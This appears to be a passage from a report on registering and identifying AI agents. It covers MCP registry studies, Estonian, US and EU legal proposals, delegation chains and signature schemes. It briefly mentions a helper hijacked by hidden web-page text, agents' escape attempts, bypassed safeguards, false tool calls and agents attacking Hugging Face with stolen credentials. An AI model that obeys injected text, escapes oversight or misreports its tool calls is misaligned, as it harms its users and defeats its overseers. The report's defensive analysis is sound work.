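Outside researchers have repeatedly measured the size of the MCP registry. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, reported that the registry held 49,562 records by 24 October.

Many registry entries point to servers that fail to start. Afsar drew 400 at random from the 7,258 active servers that users install from npm and tried to start each one once. Only 195 (48.8%) completed the opening exchange of messages. Another 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials, and two packages were unavailable. Some of the failures may have been temporary, so the share that can run is probably somewhat higher. In a hand-picked list of 24 popular and reference servers, 16 worked, so the best-known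 entries make the registry look more reliable than it is.

Servers that run on their operators' machines can disappear without any change to the registry. Wang and colleagues contacted the same 1,000 randomly chosen addresses in October and November. They could not reach 40 in October and 119 in November, although 47 of the November failures were at a single host that may have been down only temporarily. Of the 86 addresses that answered the test properly in October but not in November, 78 were still in the registry unchanged. The 1,000 entries also led to only 791 different hosts, so the number of entries is a poor measure of the number of operators.

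Copies are harder to detect. The 195 working servers in Afsar's sample offered 2,766 tools, and no two servers had tools with closely similar names and descriptions. But Afsar cites Kim and colleagues, who found widespread copying of code among MCP projects. Comparing text would miss a copied program with a rewritten description, so a registry has to examine the software to find duplicates.

Afsar found no serious formatting errors in any of the 2,766 tool definitions, but 1,626 had none of the optional labels, such as the one that warns an agent that a tool can make permanent changes. Software can automatically reject a badly formatted record, but publishers leave optional fields empty unless they have a reason to fill them in.

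Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one version had changed silently, meaning that their identifiers stayed the same while something else, such as the description or the host, changed. About 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Many may simply have switched hosting companies, but users who had approved the old server received no warning. None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains tool definitions, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the tools changed as well. Google Cloud's registry, by contrast, requires a list of tools when someone registers an MCP server.

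Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious security finding. This is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds, because the findings came from an automated scanner, and only 56% were correct in a sample Kraishan checked by hand. Larger and older projects also had more findings, and they may have had more time to change.

These studies test addresses, software and descriptions, but they do not measure how often an entry misleads readers about who runs a server, which is the error that matters most for accountability.

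### Records designed for accountability

Participants in the August 2026 workshop hosted by the Center for AI Safety and Gillian Hadfield designed an *agent profile* for parties deciding whether to trust an agent. The agent would register the profile in advance with a third party. Hadfield and colleagues leave most of its contents to each industry but want a few items standardized. The *agent bill of materials* would list the models the agent uses, the tests the models or the agent have been through, and the agent's provider. The profile would also name the principal and state what the agent may do and who gave it permission. Optional fields could cover the agent's purpose or the needs of a particular trade.

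For the Lisbon trip, the profile could list model X, its security tests, deployer A, Maria as the principal, and her permission for the agent to book a week's holiday up to a set price. The public catalogues have no fields for Maria or her permission. The agent would show the hotel a pseudonymous identifier. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive details in *escrow* and release them only through a legal process after the agent had caused harm.

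Hadfield and colleagues believe that companies could begin with existing and proposed standards, without a new law or public body. As with A-corps, though, a voluntary scheme would probably miss operators with something to hide. The list of standard items also omits an agent's parent and past incidents, even though Hadfield and colleagues want identity schemes to follow agents through copying and merging. They propose a separate *model deployment card*, a regular report from an AI company on matters such as misuse, bypassed safeguards and agents' attempts to escape. The card could show that agents on model Y often misbehave, but the hotel could not use it to check whether this particular helper had done so before.

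Chan and colleagues would attach more of that history to the instance. Their suggested attributes include earlier incidents, test results, the instance's standing instructions and memory, and links to any instances that created it or that it created. A record could group incidents at several levels, such as by instance, by user, by system version, or by a combination such as all incidents that involved hospitals and a particular version of GPT-4.

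Standing instructions may show signs of tampering but may also contain private information, so Chan and colleagues would show different parts to different parties. They would include a user's identity only where the stakes are high. They recommend limited trials in which services might restrict agents without identifiers but would still admit them.

Pautsch and colleagues built AgentHub, a research prototype that addresses how to keep a record up to date. Each agent has a standard description, which the software checks at publication. Test results apply to only one version of an agent, so a good result for an old version does not carry over to a new one. Changes in an agent's status go into a log that publishers can add to but not rewrite, and searches take that status into account by default. Pautsch and colleagues propose the statuses active, deprecated, rotated, retired and revoked, each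 with a date and a reason.

If deployer B registered its overnight change to model Y as a new version, the hotel could see that the earlier safety test no longer applied. If B changed the model without publishing a new version, the log would not show the change. AgentHub would also need information from elsewhere to connect a publisher's account to a legal person.

Withdrawing an entry can also do damage. Pautsch and colleagues cite the left-pad incident, in which the removal of one trivial package from npm disrupted thousands of software projects. If many agents depend on one base agent, revoking it could stop them all, including those that were working safely. They leave open who should have the power to revoke an agent and how separate copies of the registry should coordinate the change.

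## What do laws and legal proposals ask to be registered?

A law, unlike a catalogue, can make someone accept responsibility for an agent. Lawmakers disagree about what should be registered. Estonia's bill would register a code for an agent that acts for a person. In the United States, one bill would register the companies that provide agents, and another would have organisations list the agents on their own networks. The European Union's AI Act has a register of AI systems with certain high-risk uses. As of December 2026, the Estonian and US proposals are still bills, and the EU's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

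### Estonia's agent code

In June 2026 an advisory board set up by Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, agreed to create "AI ID codes" for agents. CPO Magazine's *Estonia Plans Digital IDs for AI Agents for Accountability Purposes* called this the first concrete government proposal of its kind. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), the codes would be for agents that act on behalf of people, companies and other organisations.

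The government wanted people to be able to have an AI assistant prepare a declaration without having to give it access to all of their rights, services and data. An agent with its own identifier could hold fewer powers than its owner. For example, it might only be allowed to view data, draw up a payment, or act within a financial limit. The announcement therefore combined the identifier with a record of the agent's mandate, so that a service could see who had sent the agent and what it was allowed to do.

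The draft law that followed in October was much narrower. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), a shared register would link each agent code to a person, and authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting. The first plan had let companies register agents and let each person register several, but the ministry limited the draft to one agent per individual and excluded companies. The government would assess how the system worked before going further.

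This avoids the difficult question of where one agent ends and another begins, but it makes the code much less informative. A person who uses one agent for travel and another for banking could register only one of them. If she registered the one for travel, the bank would have no code to check. With at most one agent per person, the register adds only one fact to Estonia's population register, which is that the person has an agent. Leaving out companies also excludes the agents that send invoices, file reports and negotiate with suppliers, for which it is often harder to tell who authorised what.

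Critics objected to both the draft's content and the speed of the process. Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) reported that the ministry allowed 12 days for comments, and that practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had criticised the draft. The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages it called the draft incomplete and contradictory, warned that it could be dangerous in its current form, and advised ministries not to approve it. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline, and the only government body that approved it was the State Chancellery.

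Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, argued that registration alone does not make an agent secure. Estonians log in to services and sign documents with a chip card (the ID card) or its phone-based equivalents, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID. Ansper thinks an agent would need authentication and signatures of comparable strength. If an agent proved its identity with a password stored in a file, and its owner had allowed it to make payments and sign contracts, stealing that password would be easier than attacking the owner's ID card and nearly as useful to a thief. The new code could then lower the security of the whole system.

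Liina Vahtras, the minister of economy and industry, replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but would not give AI agents identities of their own. This is a retreat from June, when the government promised "digital identities" for agents. The reply may reassure people who feared that software was about to gain legal status, but it does not answer Ansper, because a service will take an agent for its owner if the agent logs in with the owner's Smart-ID, whether or not the register contains a code for it.

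Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, but Parliament still has to pass it. The bill would amend the Public Information Act and let people register a unique agent code (Teige, *Estonia’s Code for AI*, 2026). Its stated purpose is to separate a person's own acts from those of an agent, and to ensure that the agent's acts are safe, controllable and connected to a specific person (Деловые ведомости, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026). The same article reports that supporters called the plan bold and critics called it a PR stunt.

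The bill offers people a code but does not require them to get one, so an unregistered agent would be at a disadvantage only if services started to insist on codes. Those services would also need to know what a registered agent is allowed to do. A separate project by the Estonian Information System Authority, *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, is preparing rules and technical foundations that public services can use to verify an agent's authority and trace its actions. Much of what the June announcement promised therefore depends more on this project than on the code.

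### Registering the provider: the AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. The bill is pending before the Senate's commerce committee. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes it as a consumer-protection measure. Large online platforms would have to give their users' agents access, and in return the companies behind the agents would have to register and accept duties towards users.

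The June draft of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* defines a *custodial user agent* as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform. The authorisation must be documented, limited in scope and revocable. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The agent's *provider* must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, before the agent uses the platform's special interface. A provider is anyone who offers or operates these agents, including a person who runs one only for herself, so someone who builds a shopping assistant at home would have to register just as a company would.

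Descriptions of the bill differ on what the registry would contain. In a press release, Senator Mark Warner (2026) promised a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) wrote that the registry would track designations (users' choices of agents), evaluate agents and catalogue trusted providers. But the draft's registration clause mentions only providers, lists no fields, and leaves the terms of registration to the FTC. A company could therefore have a single entry regardless of how many agents it has.

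The draft would let the FTC accept *self-attestation*, in which a provider vouches for itself. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The clause does not require a provider to wait for the result, so its agents could apparently use platforms for months before anyone checked the registration. A certification body could not belong to a single provider or platform, or get most of its revenue from one. Its approval would create a presumption that the provider complies, which the FTC could rebut with evidence.

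The draft would allow, but not require, a platform to turn away an agent whose provider had not registered. The platform could also exclude an agent that repeatedly helped with fraud, or one whose user had withdrawn consent. The FTC could remove a provider from the register if the provider or one of its agents broke the rules. It would treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices and count each affected user separately when setting fines, so a single fault could become very expensive for a provider with many customers.

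Several duties in the draft would produce information that the register itself lacks:

- **Logs.** An agent must keep real-time records of what it does for a user and show them to the user on request, except for records that the user has told it to delete. This suits a customer who wants to check her agent's work. It suits an investigator less well, since a user who runs a scam could have the evidence erased.
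- **Delegation.** An agent may not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express and specific permission. If Maria's agent starts eight helpers at deployer B, she would have to approve the transfer, and the helpers would owe her the same duties. The twelve helpers at deployer A need no such approval, because A operates them itself.
- **Refusals.** A platform that denies access on security or privacy grounds must report its reasons to the FTC, which would publish the report without personal or sensitive business data. Over time these reports could become a rough public history of misbehaving agents, although a refused agent is not necessarily a harmful one.

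The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would identify or develop standards for checking an agent's identity and registration status. The register would list companies, but the standards would have to cover individual agents. A platform could use the standards to confirm that a particular agent belongs to a registered provider and that the user has not revoked the agent's permission.

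The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and deal with a platform as if they were the user. The firm adds that the bill does not specify who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction such as "book a good hotel in New York" and picks a far more expensive room than the user expected. Registration would help the customer find the company to complain to, but would not settle whether that company owes her money.

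Another bill before the Senate, the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), would also register providers, but only foreign ones. Its table of contents on Congress.wiki lists a public registry of foreign providers and rules on the liability of developers and deployers. The registry complements the liability rules because a right to sue is of little use against a company that nobody can find.

### An inventory in each organisation

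Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. The bill would give NIST a year to write standards under which organisations keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of their AI agents, verify what the agents do and store tamper-proof logs. It would not create a central register. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. According to Sabin, the bill would push companies that bid for new federal contracts to meet them, and the federal cybersecurity agency would help apply them across civilian agencies.

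Gottheimer compares agents with cars, which need licence plates and insurance so that the victim of a crash can find out who is responsible. In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), he says the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". The comparison overstates what the bill would do. Police in one state can look up a driving licence issued by another, but a hospital's inventory would help only the hospital, because the owner of a network damaged by its agent could not search it.

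The inventory has an advantage over the other schemes because it starts from the agents present on a network. The sponsors note that an employee may start an agent, or a supplier's software may include one, without the organisation knowing. A register that relies on providers to come forward will miss such agents, but an organisation that searches its own machines may find them. Two organisations could also list the same agent, one because it runs the agent and the other because the agent works on its systems. If they used the same identifier, they could match their records after an incident.

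In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations should identify software and AI agents and control what they may do. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. This is more precise than Estonia's code, because two agents of one employee would have separate identities. Both documents are advisory, and neither creates a public register.

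### The EU database of high-risk systems

Under the EU's AI Act, the unit of registration is the AI system, and a system's purpose determines whether it must be registered. If a system is meant for one of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as sorting job applications or scoring people's credit, its provider must register itself and the system in an EU database before selling the system or putting it into service. Public authorities that use such a system must also register their use. A provider that fails to register risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

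These entries are more detailed than anything in the American bills. They contain the provider's name, address and contact details, the system's trade name and any other reference that makes it traceable, its intended purpose, and a short description of the data it uses and how it works. They also show whether the system is on the market, no longer on the market, or recalled, and in which countries the provider offers it. The provider attaches its declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. The public can search most of the database. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted part, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

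Few agents would appear in it, however. The list of high-risk uses includes an agent that screens applicants for an employer, but not one that books hotels, however much money it can spend. Each entry also describes a type of system, not its running copies. If a private bank uses another company's credit-scoring system, the entry identifies the maker and not the bank, so an applicant who wants to know why the system rejected her still has to start with the bank.

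The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus to simplify the Act in *Tehisintellekti käsitlev digivaldkonna koondpakett* (2025), and it has been in force since 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses on the list, and the later one to AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law.

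In an older American proposal, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) called for registering large models, a coarser unit than individual agents. On its own, such a register would identify only the model's developer, who may not know which customer's agent caused the trouble.

### Agents as legal objects

*Law at the Speed of AI*, by the lawyer Natasha Blycha and six co-authors, sets out a design that would record more about each agent than any of these bills would. The paper starts from a gap in today's technical protocols, which can show that a computer system gave an agent access, but not what legal authority the agent acted under or whether anyone had the right to grant that authority.

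The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture would register AI systems and collections of data as *legal objects*. Each object would be attached to at least one identified legal person, such as a company, and would carry a *smart legal instrument*, a set of legal terms that software can check while the agent is working. The terms could refer to the legislation and court decisions that apply to an act when it takes place.

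Suppose deployer A registers Maria's AI travel agent with permission to book hotel rooms for up to €900. When the agent tries to pay for a room, software first checks the booking against the price limit and current consumer law. If A withdraws the agent's authority, the next check fails. A single record would cover the agent, the responsible party and the mandate, which is roughly what Estonia's government first had in mind.

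*Law at the Speed of AI* would make registration a condition of taking part in the economy, with an independent registry in which government has a role. (The proposed register of A-corps would also be compulsory.) The paper's reasons go beyond harm, because agents also create value, such as data, contracts and intellectual property, that somebody has to own. Some businesses might therefore register willingly, since an entry would support their own claims as well as claims against them.

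The paper also argues that deployers would need a way to measure and insure their risk if the law made them *strictly liable*, meaning liable even when they had taken every precaution. Without such infrastructure, it argues, the risk would discourage companies from using agents at all. That seems too strong as a general rule, since insurers cover many risks without checking each act in real time. But an insurer would probably charge less if it could see exactly what an agent was allowed to do.

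The design does not settle what counts as a single registered object. The paper's definition of an AI agent includes robots and drones, copies that an agent makes of itself, and groups of agents that act together. Twenty-one cooperating agents could therefore be 21 objects, or 22 if the group is also counted. The paper lists participants outside the framework as a limitation, and the registry's governance and empirical testing as open questions.

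### One booking under each scheme

| | Estonia's agent code | AI AGENT Act | Stop Rogue AI Act | EU database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One agent per person | Provider of agents | Agent in one organisation | AI system with a listed high-risk use |
| Who registers | Individuals who want a code | Companies that offer agents, and people who run their own | Each organisation, in its own inventory | Providers, and public authorities that use the system |
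| What the record holds | A code and a link to a person | Terms that the FTC would set | Items that NIST's standards would set | Provider, purpose, status, countries and declaration of conformity |
| Who can look it up | Authorities | Platforms could check registration status | The organisation itself | The public, with exceptions |
| Without registration | No duty to register | Platforms may refuse access; the FTC can seek fines | Voluntary for most; pressure on federal contractors | Fine |
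| Status in December 2026 | Cabinet approved the bill on 12 November | Before a Senate committee | Introduced in the House | Duties for listed uses postponed to December 2027 |

Maria's trip to Lisbon, with her agent and its twenty helpers, would look different in each register. Estonia's would contain at most one code, belonging to Maria. The Senate bill's would contain two entries, for deployers A and B, but these would be compulsory only if the helpers booked through a platform with more than 50 million American customers, so a small hotel's own website would not count. Under the House bill, deployer A's inventory would list 13 agents and deployer B's would list eight, while the EU database would list none of them.

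When one of B's helpers books the same room twice, the Estonian code identifies Maria, whose name is already on the booking. The American bills would be more useful together than separately. The Senate bill would give the booking platform a registered company to contact, deployer B, and the House bill's inventory and logs would help B find the helper that made the mistake.

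## How can an action be tied to a registered agent?

A register that lists deployer B helps the hotel in Lisbon with its duplicate booking only if the hotel can show that one of B's agents made the booking. Because an identifier in the booking request could have been copied, the hotel needs a *binding*, a technical link between the register's record and the software making the request. Most current proposals build this link from digital signatures.

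As with an A-corp's signature, the signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Both are large numbers. To sign a message, the signer's software computes a short string, the signature, from the message and the private key. Anyone can then use the public key to check the signature against the message. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced that signature for exactly that message, so changing €90 to €900 makes it fail. Today's computers cannot feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so the hotel can check B's signatures but not forge them.

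Passwords and API keys lack this protection. The hotel would hold the same secret as the helper, so a thief who broke into the hotel's systems could use it to pose as the helper. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) prohibits shared secrets for this reason.

### A signed request

Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Their protocol is the main draft of the Web Bot Auth group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 standard for signing the requests that programs send to websites. The current version dates from 1 September 2026 and is still a work in progress. If B's helper used it to book a room, the steps would be:

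1. Deployer B creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file at a fixed address on its web domain. A central register can store the key itself or the address of the file. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion draft, describes a card that lists the keys together with the agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests.
2. The helper's software signs the booking request and adds three headers, which are lines of data that accompany it. One gives the address of B's key file. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the key to use, and the times at which the signature was made and will expire. The third contains the signature.
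3. The hotel's server fetches B's key file, or uses a saved copy, and finds the key. It has to look up the key and the address as a pair. If it searched by key alone, an attacker could sign with a key of its own, give B's address, and have the request attributed to B.
4. The server checks the signature, the expiry time and whether B has withdrawn the key.
5. The server logs the outcome. A request is *verified* if everything checks out, *invalid* if a check fails, and *unverified* if the server could not obtain the key. The last two need separate labels because an outage at B would make all of B's honest requests unverifiable.

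The weak point of Web Bot Auth is that it has no way to revoke a key. B can delete a stolen key from its file but cannot warn the hotel, which will keep accepting the key until its saved copy of the file expires. The draft's example file allows servers to keep a copy for 24 hours. Services could instead check each key against a central register in real time, but this would slow every request a little and let the register's operator see which agents visit which services.

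To recheck a logged signature after three months, an investigator needs the public key, but the draft advises operators to remove expired keys from their files. A register meant for investigations should keep old public keys and the dates between which each was valid.

A log entry marked "verified" can also leave the details of the booking unverified. The minimum signature covers only the website's name and the address of the key file. Anyone who captured the request could reuse the signature at the same hotel, with other dates or a more expensive room, until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. B can extend the signature to the page address and the type of request, but to cover the details of the booking, it has to add a hash of them and sign that too.

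The protocol identifies whoever controls the address of the key file, which may be a whole company. If all eight of B's helpers sign with one key, the hotel learns that the booking came from B but not which helper made it. B would need a separate key and key file for each agent it wants outsiders to be able to identify.

### Three attacks on an identifier

Chan and colleagues describe three ways to make a service accept a false record about an agent. One is *tampering*, in which an attacker changes a genuine record on its way to the service, for example by deleting a past incident. TLS, the encryption that websites already use, detects such changes.

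In *ID spoofing*, the attacker writes a new record and claims that deployer B wrote it. B can prevent this by signing its records, provided that the hotel has B's real public key and not one the attacker supplied. A trusted third party has to vouch for the key, and a register could do so.

*Instance spoofing* is harder to stop. The attacker copies a genuine record and presents it with a different agent. B's signature remains valid because the record is unchanged, so the defence has to connect the record to what the agent is doing at that moment. Chan and colleagues suggest adapting C2PA, a standard that attaches signed statements of origin to media files. In a signed request, the record would contain a public key, and the agent would have to sign with the matching private key. A copied record is then useless unless the attacker has also stolen the private key.

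These defences protect the record from outsiders, but B itself may have linked the wrong safety test or lied about the result. Chan and colleagues don't analyse whether records are accurate or whether whoever writes them can be trusted, so a register would need other ways to check both.

### Delegation chains

A signature from B's helper does not show that Maria wanted a room. She could give her agent her own login, but the hotel would then see only Maria's identity and not the agent's. An Estonian agent that uses its owner's Smart-ID has the same problem. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that such impersonation destroys accountability, and describes an alternative in which a server issues a new token that names the user and the agent in separate fields.

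*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the prompts that ask whether an app may read your calendar, and on OpenID Connect, which adds logging in. Maria would log in to an identity provider, register her agent there and sign a *delegation token*. This token refers to two others, one identifying her and one identifying the agent. It can specify the limits of the job, an expiry time, an address where services can check for revocation, and an address for logs. Registration could happen in the background when Maria creates the agent.

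Her agent then starts helpers, and each needs its own permission. Together these permissions form a *delegation chain*. The table shows what the permission for one of B's helpers should contain.

| Field | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Maria's agent | Nobody could tell whose authority the helper was using |
| Recipient | The helper's identifier or public key | Anyone who copied the permission could use it |
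| Scope | Book one room in Lisbon for up to €900 | The helper could do anything that Maria's agent may do |
| Expiry | Friday at midnight | The permission would outlast the job |
| Parent | A hash of Maria's permission to her agent | Somebody could attach the helper to another customer's job |
| Signature | Made with the agent's private key | Anyone could write a permission |

*SentinelAgent* (2026) turns these fields into a formal test. The first permission must come from a human. The recipient of each permission must be the issuer of the next, and every permission after the first must contain the hash of the one before it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) adds that no permission may grant more than its issuer holds. If S₀ is the set of actions that Maria allows, and S₁ and S₂ are the sets that the next two permissions allow, then S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂.

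In *AGENTCAP* (2026), the service checks the chain from the last helper back to the root. At every step it checks the signature, the limits and whether anyone has revoked the permission, and it never relies on an earlier result. So when Maria withdraws her agent's permission, all twenty helpers fail their next check. This is safer than the saved keys in Web Bot Auth, but each service needs access to current revocation data.

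A record of who delegated a task to whom does not by itself limit what any of them may do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that existing OAuth tokens can list a chain of acting parties without reducing each party's permissions. Separate permissions can also combine harmfully. For example, an agent allowed to read documents and send email can email a confidential document to a stranger.

The designs differ in who creates each link. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has a central server sign every link, and the server can first ask the user to approve a risky one. The paper recommends, but does not require, that the delegating agent sign as well. If both sign, a compromised server can't invent a link and the agent can't plausibly deny having made one. Without the agent's signature, an investigator has to trust the server.

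*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) lets an agent add a link to the chain without contacting a server. Each link names the issuer and recipient, narrows the scope and gives the purpose, and the last agent can add the result and cost of the job. A short-lived helper can use its own public key as its identifier. Maria's twenty helpers would then need no registry entries, because the register would list her agent and the chain would connect the helpers to it. This would keep the register from filling up with software that runs for a few seconds. However, the helpers' identifiers would survive only in logs, so nobody could recover them if the services and deployers deleted those logs.

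Computing overhead should not be an obstacle. Prakash found that each link adds 340 to 380 bytes, and that the scheme added 2.35 milliseconds to a job by several agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, less than 0.1% of the total time. The software also rejected all 600 attacks in a test that covered six types of attack. Prakash designed both the software and the test, so the result is weak evidence about types of attack that Prakash did not anticipate.

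Limits can also change during a job. If Maria raises her budget on Wednesday, a scheme such as *HDP* (2026) would issue a new permission that refers to the one it replaces. An investigator could then see which limit applied when the helper made the booking.

Writing the limits down is much harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that a few early proposals agree on preserving the chain and narrowing it at each step, but that there is no settled way to describe a task precisely enough for software and clearly enough for users. Software can easily check a price limit, but not "a nice hotel near the river". South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate such instructions into strict rules, mainly about which data and services the agent may use, and that the user approve the rules. They also warn that people who see too many approval requests stop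 reading them.

### Permanent identifiers and keys in hardware

No standard for delegation between agents exists yet. According to IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), the working group responsible for OAuth added agents to its work in June 2026, and several dozen individual drafts now cover parts of the problem. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it.

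Hood (2026), in *AGTP Identifier Chain*, proposes that every request carry two identifiers, one for the agent and one for the person or organisation accountable for it. The second must lead to a legal identity. If the owner sells the agent, the agent gets a new identifier, so a registry would have to link it to the old one to keep past incidents visible. A revoked agent's identifier stays in the registry, marked as revoked, and old logs remain readable.

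Hood also links each log entry to the agent's previous one by including a hash of it, so anyone who later edits or deletes an entry breaks the sequence. Hood treats a break as evidence of forgery or omission, though a crashed server could leave the same gap. The hashes also can't detect an entry that was false from the start, so they would not have exposed the false tool calls in the Hugging Face transcripts.

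*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes identifiers that nobody can delete, reassign or administratively revoke. Services could still refuse an agent, and whoever issued its credentials could withdraw them. Permanent identifiers would help a regulator connect incidents over several years, but they are less useful for stopping an agent, which would require action against its credentials or its operator.

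Drake's two highest levels of assurance tie an identity to a physical device, such as the security chip built into many computers. The chip signs with its private key but never releases it, so a thief who copies the agent's files does not get the key. *Attestation* is a signed statement from hardware about its own properties. For example, the chip's manufacturer can confirm that a key belongs to a genuine chip. Some machines can also attest to which software they loaded at startup.

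Hardware can protect a key from copying and make identities expensive. Drake allows each chip to support only one identity at the top two levels, so an operator needs a thousand devices to get a thousand identities. A virtual chip in a cloud data centre may protect its key well, but the operator can often create more keys cheaply. Drake therefore records the type of evidence, and admits agents without special hardware at a clearly marked lower level.

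The one-chip rule suits a long-lived agent better than a group of helpers, since Maria's twenty helpers would need twenty chips. It would be more practical to keep her agent's key in hardware and let the agent use it to sign short-lived permissions for the helpers.

Drake's levels describe how well an agent can prove its identity, and do not rate its behaviour. If hidden text on a web page hijacks B's helper, the chip will still sign the helper's requests. Attesting the software at startup would not reveal the hijacking, because the helper reads the hidden text later. The attestation also may not identify the model, because if the helper sends its questions to a model at another company, the chip in the helper's machine cannot show which model answered.

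### Tracing a scam call across two deployers

In a version of the scam-call case from Chan and colleagues, the user's agent runs at deployer A and starts two helpers, one at A and one at deployer B. The helper at B calls a pensioner, who loses money and complains to the telephone company.

The trace depends on what happened when the job passed from A to B. In the design by Liu and colleagues, the agent asks A's server for a permission that B's server will accept. A's server signs the permission, the agent passes it to the helper, and the helper presents it to B's server. B's server, which must already trust A's signing key, checks the signature and the limits, then issues a token that contains the whole chain. The helper shows the token to the telephone company, which keeps the chain with the call record so that police can work backwards from the call.

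| Link | Record that police need | Where the trace ends if the record is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Call to helper | Call record with the helper's identifier, signature and chain | At the telephone company's customer account or an IP address |
| Helper to deployer B | Registry entry or signed permission that connects the helper's key to B | At a valid signature from an unknown key |
| Helper to the agent at A | The agent's permission to the helper | At B, with the account that paid for the helper |
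| Agent to deployer A | Registry entry for the agent, kept after the agent stops running | At an identifier that nobody can look up |
| Agent to user | The user's permission and A's customer records, perhaps under a warrant | At A, with an account but no person |

The link between the two deployers is the easiest to lose, because the user can avoid creating it by opening an account at B under another name and pasting in the instructions by hand. B's helper then has a valid chain that begins with a false name. The user could also choose a deployer that issues no identifiers, or run the helper at home. The helper itself cannot remove the link from the chain, because B's server signs the whole token and any cut invalidates the signature.

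Chan and colleagues suggest that the telephone company refuse service to agents without identifiers. This would stop helpers without identifiers, but the false name would still be accepted unless B checked its customers' identities. Police might still reach the user through A's helper, because its calls can be traced to the original agent within deployer A. They would then need other evidence, such as identical scripts, to connect the user to B's calls.

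Even a complete chain proves only that the user authorised an agent that authorised the helper. If the permission was to remind customers about unpaid invoices, someone may have hijacked the helper, or the user may have hidden a scam behind harmless wording. Logs of the prompts and approvals could show which happened. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *Agent Auditing Architecture* that audits have to connect what users asked for with what agents did, across all the organisations involved. Police could use the chain to find out which deployers hold those logs.

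### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the listed parts of a message. Meunier and Major stress that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A signature also does not show which model ran or who owns the company that holds the key. For example, Deployer B could replace model Y with a cheaper one and keep signing with the same key.

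A thief can also gain control of a key. Suppose someone copies the private key of a small travel agency's agent and uses it to reserve forty rooms with stolen cards. Every hotel would log a verified request from the agency. Liu and colleagues warn that a thief can also use a stolen agent identity to start new delegation chains. Helper agents unknown to the agency would then present valid chains leading back to it.

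Chan and colleagues fear that people who rely too heavily on identifiers will accuse innocent users, who may lack the money or expertise to show what went wrong. The better the system's reputation, the harder it would be for the agency to convince a court of its innocence. The agency would be in a worse position if it were an A-corp, since any action with the company's signature would count as the company's own. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had stolen signing keys as well as credentials, the logs would have contained what looked like cryptographic proof against the keys' owners.

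The agency can report the theft, and the register can publish the date the key became unsafe. Services with a saved copy may still accept the key for some time. The thief may also have had the key for weeks before anyone noticed, which casts doubt on genuine signatures from that period. Chan and colleagues recommend that everyone who can see an identifier also be able to see if it has been compromised, and that investigators never treat the identifier as conclusive.

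A more detailed registry entry could support the agency's account. In *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), the entry ties each agent's key to its user and to a named device and network address. That record would help the agency if the forty bookings came from elsewhere, but not if a thief had worked from the agency's own server. *MAGIQ* also assumes that an attacker can clone a corrupted agent along with its keys, in which case a signature cannot show which copy acted.

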